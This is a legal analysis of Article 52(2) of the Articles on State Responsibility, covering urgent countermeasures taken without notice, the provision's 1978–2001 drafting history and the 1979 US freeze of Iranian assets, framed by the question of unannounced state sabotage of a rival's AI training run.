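# Urgent countermeasures without notice: Article 52(2) and unannounced sabotage of AI training runs

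## Countermeasures, notice and the exception for urgent cases

In international law, a state takes a countermeasure when it breaks an obligation it owes another state in order to make that state stop or repair its own earlier breach. The act would otherwise be unlawful, but the earlier breach makes it lawful within limits. One limit is that the state must normally give notice and offer to negotiate before it acts. There is an exception for urgent cases, and the standard example is a government that freezes foreign bank deposits before their owner can move them. The exception also bears on the newer question of whether a state could lawfully sabotage a rival's AI training run (the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters) without warning, on the ground that a warning would lead the rival to hide the run or speed it up.

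The rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually shortened to the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted the Articles and adopted them with a Commentary that explains each one. The United Nations publishes the two together.

### A breach and a lawful reply

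Suppose two neighbouring states have agreed by treaty to let each other's fishing boats land their catch. One of them closes its harbours to the other's boats. The injured state protests, announces that it will close its own harbours unless the ban ends, and offers talks. When these fail, it closes its harbours. This closure also departs from the treaty, but it is lawful because it responds to a breach and aims to end it. Once the first state lifts its ban and repairs any damage, the injured state must reopen its harbours. The response need not involve the same obligation as the breach. The injured state could have withheld a payment due under an unrelated agreement, although a response in the same field is easier to defend as proportionate.

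If the neighbour had recalled its ambassador or cut off voluntary aid, it would not have needed the law of countermeasures. Lawyers call such steps retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation and so need no justification. An embargo can also be retorsion if no treaty forbids it. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, remarks that states rarely label their countermeasures as such, which often makes it hard to tell one form of self-help from another.

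### What every countermeasure must satisfy

A state may take countermeasures only in response to an existing breach. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it violates one of its obligations. The obligation must bind the state at the time, so a treaty it never joined gives no ground for a countermeasure against it. An expected breach gives no ground either. Dias applies this rule strictly but accepts that a series of connected acts, such as many small attacks that together knock a website offline, may amount to a single continuing breach, in which case the injured state may respond before the next act occurs.

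The breach must also be attributable to the target state. The conduct of its ministries, armed forces and courts is attributable automatically. The conduct of a private company or a group of hackers is attributable only in some situations, for example when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts their conduct as its own. The state may also be responsible for failing to prevent private conduct that international law obliged it to prevent. International law does not oblige the injured state to publish its evidence on any of these points.

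The right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state, which Article 42 defines as the state to which the target owed the obligation. If the target owed the obligation to a group of states, a member counts as injured if the breach specially affects it, and every member does if the breach radically changes the position of all of them with respect to further performance of the obligation. The ILC left open whether other states may take countermeasures to protect a common interest.

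A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, by ending the breach if it is still going on and repairing the harm. Article 49 excludes punishment. It is less clear whether a state may use a countermeasure to end the breach directly, for example by breaking into the foreign computers from which an attack comes and disabling them. Dias thinks it may, arguing that "to induce" compliance can include securing it, and that several governments used similar language during the ILC's work. This reading strains the word "induce" a little, since disabling computers stops a government without persuading it. The question matters a good deal for sabotage, which usually works by disabling its target rather than by persuasion.

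Article 51 also requires a countermeasure to be proportionate, meaning commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake on both sides. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, applied this test to a dispute over a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary had refused to complete the works it had promised by treaty, which the Court held was an unjustified breach. Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river. The Court found the diversion disproportionate despite Hungary's breach, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource, with continuing effects on the ecology of the river banks.

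Article 50 prohibits countermeasures that involve force. Dias reads this ban as covering even minor uses of military force, and cyber operations that amount to them. Countermeasures must also respect fundamental human rights, the inviolability of diplomats and their premises, and any procedure the two states have already accepted for settling the dispute. If a countermeasure violates the rights of a third state that did no wrong, the violation is not excused and that state has a claim of its own, although it must bear incidental losses such as a fall in trade.

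Countermeasures are temporary. Under Article 49(3), a state must choose them "as far as possible" so that it can later resume the obligations it has suspended. The qualification matters because some effects, such as the loss of a fishing season, cannot be undone. The ILC asks a state with several lawful and effective options to pick one that allows it to resume performance. It adds in the Commentary that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, in which case the act would not be a countermeasure. Dias thinks that objection could apply to cyber measures that permanently destroy property, but notes that the duty is not absolute. The countermeasure must end once the target has stopped its breach and made reparation. Before then, it must be suspended without undue delay if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the target obstructs that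 procedure.

The test for whether a breach occurred is objective, and a state that is mistaken bears the consequences. A government may believe in good faith, on respectable intelligence, that its rival has violated a treaty. If the rival did not, the government's countermeasure has no legal justification, and the government is responsible for a wrongful act. The ILC says that such a state acts "at its own risk". Dias mentions suggestions that good faith might reduce, but not remove, this responsibility. Even a state that may be right can have trouble proving the breach. In 2008 Mexico defended a tax before an arbitral tribunal as a countermeasure against the United States. The United States was not a party to the case, so the tribunal had no power to decide whether the alleged American breach had happened. Partly for that reason, it could not accept the defence.

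### The text of Article 52

Article 52(1) requires an injured state to do two things before it takes countermeasures. Under (a), it must make a prior demand, calling upon the responsible state (the one that committed the breach) to fulfil its obligations to stop and to make reparation. Under (b), it must "notify the responsible State of any decision to take countermeasures" and offer to negotiate. The demand concerns the breach, while the notice concerns the injured state's planned response.

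The ILC, building on a 1978 arbitration between France and the United States, explained that these steps give the target a chance to answer the claim and reconsider its position before facing countermeasures, which are exceptional and can have serious consequences. They also help the state planning countermeasures, which is responsible if it acts on a mistaken claim, because a target that hears the accusation can show that it is false. The demand and the notice may go out close together or at the same time, and where the states have been arguing for months, the demand will usually have been made already.

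Paragraph 2 is a single sentence. It opens with "Notwithstanding paragraph 1 (b)" and permits the injured state to "take such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights".

The opening words of Article 52(2) set aside only paragraph 1(b). In urgent cases, a state may therefore skip the notice and the offer of talks, but it must still make the prior demand. The ILC could have written "notwithstanding paragraph 1" if it had wanted to lift both duties. Some states and scholars would also drop the demand in urgent cases, especially for cyber operations, where it might expose a secret capability or give the target time to evade. Dias accepts that this concern is genuine but concludes that customary law has not dropped the requirement.

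Part of the reason is that the demand is so easy to make, since it needs no special form. A public condemnation of the breach may be enough, and so may a collective protest such as a General Assembly resolution, provided that it covers the conduct in question. An injured state could even make its demand and act immediately afterwards. This works well when the breach is public and only the countermeasure is secret, but less well when the breach itself is hidden, because the target then learns from the demand alone that someone has discovered it.

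An urgent countermeasure must still meet all the conditions for countermeasures described in the previous part. It must respond to an existing breach attributable to the state it targets, aim to bring that state back into compliance, be proportionate, avoid force, be reversible where possible, and come to an end. Urgency shortens the procedure but doesn't relax any of these conditions. A state that fears a breach next month therefore has no right to act under paragraph 2, however urgent its problem, because the breach has not yet occurred.

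"Urgent" and "necessary" are separate tests. A matter may be urgent even though notice would do no harm, for instance when the target cannot escape the measure. The injured state can then give notice and act the same week. The measure must also be necessary to "preserve" the state's rights, which better describes stopping things from getting worse than winning the dispute outright.

### Why notice can defeat itself

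The ILC explained the exception in paragraph 6 of the Commentary to Article 52. A state that has committed a breach and refuses to stop may try to protect itself from countermeasures, for example by withdrawing its assets from banks in the injured state. Modern communications let it do so very quickly. If the injured state announces on Friday that it will freeze the deposits on Monday, there may be nothing left to freeze. Notice is supposed to make the target reconsider under the threat of the measure. If the target can use the notice period to move its money, the threat no longer works, and so notice, as the ILC put it, "might frustrate its own purpose".

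Paragraph 6 protects two kinds of right. The first covers the injured state's rights in the subject matter of the dispute. If two states are disputing a sum of money and the debtor is about to send it abroad, a freeze preserves the money. The second is the right to take countermeasures at all. In the fishing dispute, the bank deposits are unrelated to harbours or boats, but they may be the injured state's only leverage over its neighbour, and it may act to preserve that leverage.

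This protection of the power to respond is much the broader of the two. Without a limit, it would effectively eliminate the duty of notice, because almost any target can do something to weaken a measure it sees coming. The limit has to come from the word "necessary". An injured state may act without notice only if giving notice would have prevented it from taking the measure, and the convenience of surprise is not enough.

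The ILC's examples also support a narrow reading. They are temporary stay orders, the temporary freezing of assets and "similar measures", and even these only "could" qualify, depending on the circumstances. All of them keep things as they are without destroying anything, and the state that imposed them can lift them. An advocate of wider use can answer that the list is open, and that Article 49 requires reversibility only as far as possible. That is a fair textual point, but the advocate must still explain how a destructive act is similar to a freeze.

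Neither the exception nor paragraph 6 expressly requires the injured state to notify the target afterwards. But the ILC wrote that the injured state may act "even before any notification", which seems to postpone notice rather than cancel it. The purpose of countermeasures also supports later notice, because a government that does not know who has acted against it, or over what, can hardly take the act as a reason to comply. Dias relies on the general duty to settle disputes peacefully. The injured state can still notify the target and offer talks after the measure, which keeps a settlement possible. On her account, a state may even skip prior notice in cases that are not urgent, as long as notice would defeat the measure and a peaceful settlement remains possible.

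### How firmly the duty of notice binds

Her position goes beyond the text of Article 52, and she can take it because the Articles on State Responsibility are not a treaty. They bind states only where they match custom, the unwritten law that arises from what states generally do and accept as law. The Articles are still highly regarded, and the United Nations' *Materials on the responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts* (2023) collects 453 instances in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to them. But governments have never agreed on whether to turn them into a convention. They were still divided in late 2025, according to the summary of the latest debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, and the next debate is due in 2028. The Assembly adopted a resolution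 on the subject on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly* (2025). The draft before it only commended the Articles to governments and continued the discussion.

In that debate, two states with large cyber forces questioned how far the articles reflect custom. Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, said for the United States that certain articles go beyond existing custom. Reisman (2025), in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, said for the United Kingdom that the articles mix codified custom with proposals for new law, and that states still disagree about the proportions. Neither speaker singled out Article 52. On that article, Dias finds the prior demand well supported by judgments and practice, but doubts that the duty to notify and offer talks in advance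 is custom, because several governments rejected it during the drafting. A state that strikes without notice can thus plead the exception or deny that it owed notice, but it has no similar way to avoid the requirement of a breach.

### Five questions for any unannounced measure

Five questions help to sort the cases, from a frozen bank account to a sabotaged computer.

1. Was there already a breach? If not, the inquiry ends, however dangerous the target's conduct may have been.

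2. Had the injured state told the target to stop? An old protest will serve if it covered the same conduct. On the ILC's text a state that never made any demand falls outside the exception, though some governments would disagree.

3. Would notice have defeated the measure? This is a question of fact about the target: what it could have moved, hidden or finished between the letter and the act.

4. Did the measure hold things in place or destroy them? Much lies between a freeze and a demolition, and an interruption that costs the target a month's work is harder to classify than either.

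5. Did the injured state tell the target afterwards? Silence does not by itself breach the words of Article 52(2). It does make it harder to believe that the aim was to bring the target back to its obligations, and it leaves the target with nobody to negotiate with.

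## How the exception was drafted, 1978 to 2001

The ILC settled the wording of Article 52(2) in 2001, after nine years of competing drafts. The history begins with the 1978 *Air Services* arbitration between the United States and France, which concerned a countermeasure that one state announced but never carried out.

### The Air Services arbitration

In 1960 France and the United States agreed that American airlines could fly from the West Coast to Paris via London, and French airlines could fly to Los Angeles via Montreal. According to the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) told the French authorities in February 1978 that it would resume the London route on 1 May, with passengers changing in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France refused. The 1946 air agreement dealt with such changes of aircraft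 only on French and American soil, and France took this to mean that a change in a third country needed its approval. Pan Am flew anyway. For two days the French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the aircraft at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without letting anyone off.

The United States had already asked France to reconsider, and on 4 May it proposed binding arbitration. On 9 May the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air transport, prepared for a response by ordering two French airlines to file their schedules. France accepted arbitration in principle four days later but objected that the Americans had acted before direct negotiations were exhausted. On 31 May the Board ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan Am's service out. This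 second order never took effect. On 11 July the two governments signed an arbitration agreement that required the Board to withdraw its orders at once.

France therefore had six weeks' warning of the flight ban and had known of the American complaint since March, so the case is not a precedent for a surprise measure. Notice seems to have worked as intended, since France knew the date and the loss it faced, and the two sides agreed on a procedure one day before the ban was due. But their legal experts had been meeting since 1 June, so it is hard to say how much the deadline contributed.

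The three arbitrators had to decide whether the United States could take countermeasures during negotiations. They had some sympathy for the idea that negotiating states must not aggravate their dispute, but in their view neither general international law nor the 1946 agreement, which contained several duties to consult, banned countermeasures during talks. They did warn that countermeasures can provoke a further reaction and worsen the conflict. They therefore said that a countermeasure should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party", and should be accompanied by a genuine effort to resolve the dispute.

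The parties may take countermeasures while they still have to agree on how to start an arbitration, because they are still negotiating. Once a tribunal is in place and can order interim measures of protection (temporary orders that safeguard each side's rights until judgment), a party may no longer start countermeasures to the extent that those orders can achieve the same ends. Part of the right to take countermeasures may therefore survive if the tribunal's powers are narrow. A state that takes countermeasures before the tribunal can act must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration, and the arbitrators found that the United States had done so.

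The tribunal upheld the American action unanimously, although both governments had agreed that its answer on this point would only be advisory. Paul Reuter, the arbitrator France had appointed, added that one could still seriously doubt whether the flight ban was proportionate. The tribunal's president was the Dutch lawyer Willem Riphagen. In 1979, the International Law Commission (ILC) made him its special rapporteur on state responsibility, the member who prepares drafts for the others to debate.

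### Unannounced freezes and the 1992 proposal

Riphagen wanted to exempt conservatory measures, which protect a claim until someone can decide it, from any duty of prior demand. His successor, the Italian lawyer Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, was much stricter. In *Quatrième rapport sur la responsabilité des États*, Arangio-Ruiz (1992) reviewed state practice since the nineteenth century and found that governments had nearly always made a demand before they acted, even in the days of gunboat diplomacy. The arbitrators in the 1928 *Naulilaa* case between Portugal and Germany had held that a reprisal was lawful only after an unsuccessful demand. France relied on that award in *Air Services*. The United States replied that the rule applied only to armed reprisals, and that it had complied anyway.

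In the older practice, states that used force to rescue their citizens abroad sometimes made no demand first, and Arangio-Ruiz thought the immediate danger might explain this. After 1945, states carrying out such rescues usually gave some warning. In 1975 the United States sent Cambodia a 24-hour ultimatum before it tried to free the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian troops were holding. Without endorsing the use of force, Arangio-Ruiz concluded that states regard a demand as necessary even when the wrong is grave and the remedy urgent, and that a government acting quickly can still make one.

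Freezes of foreign assets did not fit this pattern. After the Second World War, the United States froze Bulgarian, Hungarian, Polish and Romanian assets, apparently without a prior demand. In August 1990, the United States, the United Kingdom and France froze Iraqi assets immediately after the invasion of Kuwait. They acted as the UN Security Council condemned the invasion, four days before it imposed sanctions. Ghana, however, froze French assets in 1960 only after repeated protests against French nuclear tests in the Sahara.

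Arangio-Ruiz suggested that states may have made no formal demand because they had already exchanged accusations and arguments, so a demand would have added nothing. This would make the freezes weaker evidence for a right to act by surprise than they first appear. A government that has been in a public quarrel for months knows what its opponent wants, although it may not know that its bank deposits are about to be frozen. The practice therefore supports acting without notice of the measure, but gives little support to acting against a state that has never heard the complaint. Article 52(2) later made the same distinction between notice of the measure and notice of the complaint.

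He also defined conservatory measures narrowly. A measure had to actually protect a claim while a settlement procedure ran, and a protective motive was not enough. Such measures would probably be reversible, mostly economic, and worth no more than the compensation the injured state could claim. On that basis, a state owed ten million dollars could hold up to ten million of its debtor's money, but could not freeze more to put pressure on the debtor. Even the reversible measures he described could last a long time. The United States released the Romanian assets in 1959, the Polish ones in 1960 and the Hungarian ones only in 1973, each time after an agreement on compensation.

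His proposed Article 12 would have required an injured state to exhaust the available means of peaceful settlement before it took countermeasures, and to give "appropriate and timely communication" of its intention. Conservatory measures did not have to wait for the settlement procedures. Without this exception, a state could have spent years in conciliation and arbitration while the assets disappeared.

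### The 1996 draft

Most members of the ILC thought this went too far. They put off a decision on Article 12 and reached a compromise only in 1996, the year Arangio-Ruiz resigned as special rapporteur. Tams (2002), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, writes that the 1996 provisions on countermeasures bore "all the marks of a compromise" drafted in a hurry.

Article 48 of the 1996 draft replaced the duty to exhaust settlement procedures with a duty to negotiate first. That duty was "without prejudice" to the injured state's right to take "interim measures of protection which are necessary to preserve its rights". The ILC had borrowed the phrase "interim measures of protection" from the law of courts. In *Air Services*, it meant orders that a tribunal could make to preserve the situation until judgment. Under the 1996 draft, an injured state could take such measures on its own authority.

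States had more freedom than under the 1992 proposal, because they had to negotiate but no longer had to complete arbitration or conciliation first. They therefore needed the exception less often. The class of excepted measures stayed narrow, however, since the words "interim" and "protection" both suggest a measure that keeps a claim alive until the parties can settle it. The text omitted Arangio-Ruiz's limit on value, although the general rule of proportionality still applied.

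The draft also let a state facing countermeasures bring the dispute to arbitration without the other side's consent, and the injured state then had to suspend its measures. A government that froze assets without any talks might soon have to defend the freeze before arbitrators. This safeguard made it easier to accept countermeasures taken without prior negotiations, but it was removed in the next round of drafting.

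### The governments' objections

The ILC sent the draft to governments and asked for comments by the start of 1998. The United Kingdom and the United States doubted that the ILC needed detailed rules and preferred one general article recognising countermeasures. Others thought the law too uncertain to codify. Tams reports two main complaints about Article 48.

The United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, France and Mexico all commented on the duty to negotiate first. Critics pointed out that talks and countermeasures do not always happen in separate periods, and that a state often takes countermeasures to bring the other side back to negotiations. The *Air Services* award supported them, since the arbitrators had refused to ban countermeasures during negotiations. A state in breach could also abuse the duty by dragging out the talks to keep its opponent from responding, a point that the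 United Kingdom and the United States pressed again in 2001.

The other complaint, from Ireland, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, was that the interim category was unclear. Countermeasures are temporary, so in a sense all of them are interim. The draft also gave little guidance on how pressing a situation had to be before a state could skip the talks. Even Arangio-Ruiz had conceded in a 1994 article that the concept could not be clearly defined.

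It is less clear that these governments denied any duty to give notice. Dias holds that several governments rejected such a duty during the drafting, whereas Tams, writing soon afterwards, says the ILC accepted notification and prior demand "without much debate" when it revised the draft. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a government can object to compulsory negotiation without objecting to notice, and the ILC can keep a duty that some governments dislike. But the complaints Tams describes, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Germany, are better evidence against compulsory negotiation than against notice. They are not enough to show that custom never required any warning.

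Defenders of notice usually reply that it limits escalation, the danger the *Air Services* arbitrators had described. In support, Arangio-Ruiz noted that rival states in the Cold War often accused each other of violating their airspace, yet almost always avoided reprisals. He attributed this to their opening demands, which led to attempts at negotiation or arbitration and gave governments an alternative to acting alone. The example is suggestive, but states that feared a nuclear war had other reasons for restraint. It also concerns demands for redress, which can start talks without any notice of a planned countermeasure. A more modest argument for notice itself is that a government that knows what is coming, and why, is less likely to mistake a limited response for the start of something worse.

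### What the International Court of Justice required in 1997

While governments were preparing their comments, the ICJ decided the Danube case, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. In a passage that the International Law Commission (2001) quoted in its draft Commentary, the Court said that a countermeasure must respond to "a previous international wrongful act of another State" and be directed against that state. The Court also said that the injured state must first have called on the other to stop its wrongful conduct or make reparation. Czechoslovakia had met this condition by asking Hungary many times to resume work on the dams.

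In the judgment, the Court spoke of a call to stop or repair, which is the demand in Article 52(1)(a), and did not add a separate duty to announce the countermeasure itself. Tams therefore overstates the judgment a little in citing it for a requirement of prior notification. It supports the demand more firmly than the notice, which helps to explain why the ILC could lift the notice requirement in urgent cases and keep the demand.

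### From the 2000 draft to the final text

The Australian lawyer James Crawford took over as special rapporteur in 1997. His *Third report on State responsibility* (Crawford, 2000) presented countermeasures as a way for an injured state to invoke another state's responsibility. The ILC had by then provisionally decided to separate countermeasures from compulsory dispute settlement. It debated the report between May and August 2000 and took note of a complete new text on 17 August.

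The 2000 draft separated the steps that the 1996 draft had run together. An injured state had to call on the other state to comply, notify it of any decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. An exception allowed the injured state to take "provisional and urgent countermeasures" necessary to preserve its rights without giving this notice or offering to negotiate. The next paragraph barred all countermeasures except these while the parties negotiated in good faith and without undue delay.

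In 1996 the exception mainly freed a state from having to negotiate first. In 2000 it acquired its present function by also expressly freeing the state from having to announce the measure. It still covered only measures that were both provisional and urgent.

In 2001 the ILC dropped the ban on countermeasures during good-faith talks, which addressed the complaint that a state could avoid countermeasures by negotiating endlessly. It also removed the word "provisional", so the text attached to the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) refers only to "urgent countermeasures". By then the ILC had also removed all its provisions on settling disputes, including the target's right to start arbitration on its own.

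The changes gave injured states more freedom overall. The description of the excepted measures became broader, and the target lost a quick way to challenge them. But the exception also excused much less. In 1992 it could spare a state years of proceedings, and in 1996 a round of negotiations. By 2001 an ordinary countermeasure required only a demand, a notice and an offer of talks. An urgent one let the state skip the notice and the offer, which also denied the target time to react. Tams considered the practical importance of Article 52(2) limited for this reason. That is fair for most disputes, but not for those in which the target can escape the measure once notified.

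### A narrow and a wide reading

On a narrow reading, Article 52(2) covers only interim, conservatory measures. The drafting history gives this reading considerable support. The phrase about preserving rights comes from the 1996 text, where it described interim measures of protection, and it remained in each later version. The Commentary's examples, stay orders and temporary freezes, also fit this reading. Its supporters can explain why "provisional" was dropped without conceding that the scope changed. The word was redundant because Article 49 already limits every countermeasure to non-performance "for the time being". It had also helped distinguish the measures a state could take during negotiations, but that distinction became unnecessary when the ILC removed the ban on acting during negotiations.

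The wide reading extends the exception to any countermeasure that notice would defeat. The best argument for it is that the ILC had before it two drafts with a limiting adjective and adopted a text without one. Several governments had also told the ILC that no one could define an interim measure, so it would be odd to read that category back into the final text. The Commentary also supports this reading, because it protects the right to take countermeasures at all. Tams wondered whether the ILC could have reached "the same result" by requiring notice only where it does not run counter to the object of the countermeasure. That wording is very close to the wide reading, and Tams treated it as a clearer way to write the existing rule.

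In many cases the two readings give the same result. Suppose a cargo ship owned by the responsible state is in the injured state's port and will sail as soon as its owner hears of trouble. On either reading, the injured state may detain the ship without notice. Even on the wide reading, it may not then sell the ship without notice. The detained ship cannot leave, so giving notice of the sale would not let it escape, and skipping notice is not "necessary". Where a holding measure is available (one that keeps things as they are and can be lifted), the necessity test favours it.

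The narrow and wide readings lead to different results when a countermeasure would not conserve any asset or claim. Suppose the injured state supplies its neighbour with satellite weather data under a treaty and wants to suspend the service in response to a breach. If it gives a week's notice, the neighbour will switch suppliers and the suspension will have no effect. The narrow reading still requires notice, because stopping the data conserves nothing. The wide reading allows the state to act at once, because notice would destroy its only leverage.

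The wide reading fits the adopted words better, and the satellite case probably falls within them. The state can restore the service the next day, so the measure's effects are close to those of a freeze. A destructive measure is much harder to bring within the exception. It looks nothing like the Commentary's examples, Arangio-Ruiz expected conservatory measures to be reversible, and the 2000 draft required urgent countermeasures to be provisional. The ILC later deleted the word "provisional", but that is weak evidence that it meant to allow unannounced destruction.

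### The exception in court

None of the decisions that shaped the drafts upheld a surprise measure. In *Air Services* France had six weeks' warning, and in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* Hungary had received repeated requests. An earlier dispute came closer to the problem. After hijackers destroyed an Indian aircraft at Lahore, India suspended Pakistani flights over its territory. According to Arangio-Ruiz, Pakistan complained to the ICJ that India had suspended the flights at the same moment as it demanded compensation. India answered that Pakistan had given no satisfactory reply and had left India no choice. The Court's 1972 decision concerned the powers of the International Civil Aviation Organization's council, so it did not settle whether a state may make a demand and take a countermeasure at the same time.

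All three decisions are older than Article 52(2), and none of them applied a rule like it. It is unclear whether any court or tribunal has upheld a measure under the paragraph since 2001. A government that pleads the exception would have to cite such a ruling or argue from the text, the Commentary and state practice, which mostly consists of states freezing each other's money.

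## Freezing foreign assets without warning: Iran in 1979 and Russia in 2022

The best-documented of these freezes began on 14 November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter blocked the Iranian government's assets without warning, ten days after militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran. His order predates Article 52(2) by more than twenty years, but the case closely resembles the Commentary's example of bank deposits that are about to be withdrawn.

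### Ten days in November 1979

At about 10:30 a.m. on 4 November, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's history, several hundred demonstrators overran the embassy and took 63 Americans hostage. The United States protested through its chargé d'affaires, who had been at the Iranian Foreign Ministry during the attack and remained there. On 7 November Carter sent Ramsey Clark, a former attorney general, with a message for Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's de facto ruler. Iran first agreed to receive Clark but turned him away after he landed in Istanbul to change planes, according to the U.S. government's answers published by the International Court of Justice. On 9 November the United States took the matter to the UN Security Council.

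Carter's lawyers were preparing a freeze at the same time. On 7 November they advised that he could block Iranian assets once he had declared a national emergency, and on 11 November they set out the steps for blocking them immediately. The Treasury started drafting the order several days before he signed it. On 12 November Carter stopped American purchases of Iranian oil, which showed Iran that economic measures had begun but did not notify it of a freeze.

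Iran's acting foreign minister, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, then hastened the freeze. *Why did Chase move so fast?*, Field and Adam's account for the finance magazine *Euromoney*, reports that he told a press conference in Tehran on 14 November that Iran would withdraw its reserves from American banks. Tehran was eight and a half hours ahead of Washington, where, by one account that the Justice Department cites, a Treasury watch officer read a French wire report of the plan at 4:45 a.m. Treasury Secretary William Miller established that no money had left yet, woke Carter at 5:45 and recommended the freeze. Carter signed the order at 8:00, three and a quarter hours after the officer read the report.

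*Executive Order 12170* (Carter, 1979) blocked all property of the Iranian government, its agencies and its central bank that was under American jurisdiction or held by anyone subject to it. The order took effect immediately. Bani-Sadr announced in response the next day that Iran had nationalised all American assets in the country.

### The money and how fast it could leave

Carter (1979) said in *Blocking Iranian Government Property Announcement on the President's Action*, his public statement on the day of the freeze, that he could not yet give the amounts. Five days later the Treasury published estimates, which Field and Adam list. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York held $1.2 billion in securities and $600 million in gold, and the Treasury held $400 million for Iranian military purchases. American banks at home held over $1 billion, and other companies held over $500 million. The largest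 part, over $4 billion, was in foreign branches and subsidiaries of American banks.

These figures were too low. Robert Carswell, who was deputy Treasury secretary during the crisis, later wrote in *Economic Sanctions and the Iran Experience* that the first official estimate was more than $8 billion. A census completed eight months later found over $11 billion, and interest eventually raised the total to more than $12 billion.

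Iran could not have withdrawn most of the frozen assets in a week. Carswell thinks Iran had between $1 billion and $2 billion in deposits available immediately, and could perhaps have raised another $6 billion over the following year as it sold securities and its fixed-term deposits matured. An Iranian source told Field and Adam that only $1 billion was on call. Carswell calls Bani-Sadr's threat to "attack" the dollar almost surreal, because the market for dollar deposits outside the United States was worth $400 billion and American reserves were ample.

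That does not make the freeze unnecessary, since harm to the dollar and the loss of the deposits are separate matters. Even a few days' notice would have let Iran withdraw its most liquid deposits. But the case for acting without notice was much stronger for those deposits than for the ones Iran couldn't withdraw for months. The best defence of a complete freeze is that on 14 November the Treasury did not know which deposits Iran could withdraw quickly, or even how large the deposits were.

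### The American justifications

Under domestic law, Carter relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block foreign property in an emergency. He announced the order as a response to reports that Iran was about to withdraw its funds, and said its purpose was to protect the claims of the United States and its citizens. Miller told reporters that the freeze was "purely in response" to the withdrawal plan and had nothing to do with the takeover of the embassy.

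The threatened withdrawal of Iran's deposits would have been a poor justification in international law, because a countermeasure has to respond to a breach and a depositor that withdraws its money normally violates nothing. Carter's report to Congress on the same day was better for his case, since according to Carswell it named both aims, the release of the hostages and the protection of American claims. Carter put more emphasis on the embassy as the crisis went on. In *Economic Sanctions Against Iran*, Carter (1980) put the hostage-taking "in flagrant violation of international law" ahead of the threatened withdrawal. By the following January, in *United States-Iran Agreement on Release of the American Hostages*, Carter (1981) described the freeze as a response to a series of aggressive Iranian actions, including the attack on the embassy.

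The government also had to defend the order's reach abroad. It claimed power over American banks wherever they operated. It also argued that almost all dollar payments pass through accounts in New York, which it could block without acting abroad, and that the rules of the International Monetary Fund permitted the freeze. Iran sued the banks in London and elsewhere, but no court gave a final ruling before the crisis ended. The government did retreat on some assets held abroad in other currencies. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows officials agreeing within days to release between $300 million and $500 million of them, because a ban on transactions in pounds at a London bank would probably conflict with British law.

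In its judgment of 24 May 1980, the International Court of Justice (1980) held that Iran had violated its obligations to protect the embassy and its staff. It discussed the American measures only to address a possible objection that they barred the United States from relying on its 1955 treaty of amity with Iran. The Court answered that the measures came after the seizure of the embassy, in response to what Washington believed were grave and manifest violations, and that in any case they could not bar the United States from using the treaty's procedure for settling disputes. Platon Morozov, the Soviet judge, complained in an opinion published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 1980) that the majority treated the American actions, which he said violated the treaty and the UN Charter, as "some kind of normal counter-measures".

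Dias cites the judgment as noting an American right to take countermeasures. The passage is favorable to the United States, but it contains no ruling that the freeze was lawful and does not mention notice.

### The Algiers Accords

Iran released the remaining 52 hostages on 20 January 1981, one day after it and the United States concluded the Algiers Accords, which Algeria had brokered. By then the money was hard to return, because American creditors had obtained court orders against much of it and the US government had let banks use more than $2 billion of the overseas deposits to pay off their own loans to Iran. Carswell thinks Carter might simply have lifted the freeze if Iran had freed the hostages in the first few months.

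Under the settlement, almost $3.7 billion of the $5.6 billion in overseas deposits went to repay loans from groups of American and foreign banks. Another $1.4 billion went into escrow (held by a third party until a dispute is settled) to cover other bank loans and disputed interest. Iran received just under $3 billion in cash, most of it from the Federal Reserve. The American Presidency Project's *Direction to Transfer Iranian Government Assets Held by Domestic Banks* reproduces the order that made banks in the United States hand over their Iranian deposits with interest from the day of the freeze. A new arbitral tribunal in The Hague took over the remaining commercial claims.

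The United States had promised to restore Iran's financial position "in so far as possible" to what it had been before the freeze. In 1986 the two governments were still arguing before the tribunal over what this meant for a balance left in one of the settlement funds. *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Holtzmann, Aldrich, and Brower* (1986) maintained that the promise had nothing to do with that dispute. The two sides settled Iran's claim to the $400 million in its military purchase account only in 2016, when the United States agreed to add $1.3 billion in interest.

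### How well the freeze fits the exception

The Iranian freeze does very well on the five questions for any unannounced measure. Iran was in breach before the freeze on 14 November. The Court found that Iran had failed from the first day in its duty to protect the embassy, and that the occupation became Iran's own act once its leaders endorsed it. Iran had also heard the demand to free the hostages, since the Court wrote that Iran "was left in no doubt" about the American reaction. The United States had offered talks before the freeze, although an urgent measure can skip that step, and the attempt failed in Istanbul.

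Urgency is even easier to show, because Iran had announced the step that notice of a freeze would have provoked, so the United States didn't have to guess how Iran would use a warning. Iran learned of the measure at once, knew who had taken it, and could end it by releasing its captives. The Carter administration also decided against seizing the assets outright, partly because, as Carswell explains, an asset is "hard to preserve and return" once a government owns it.

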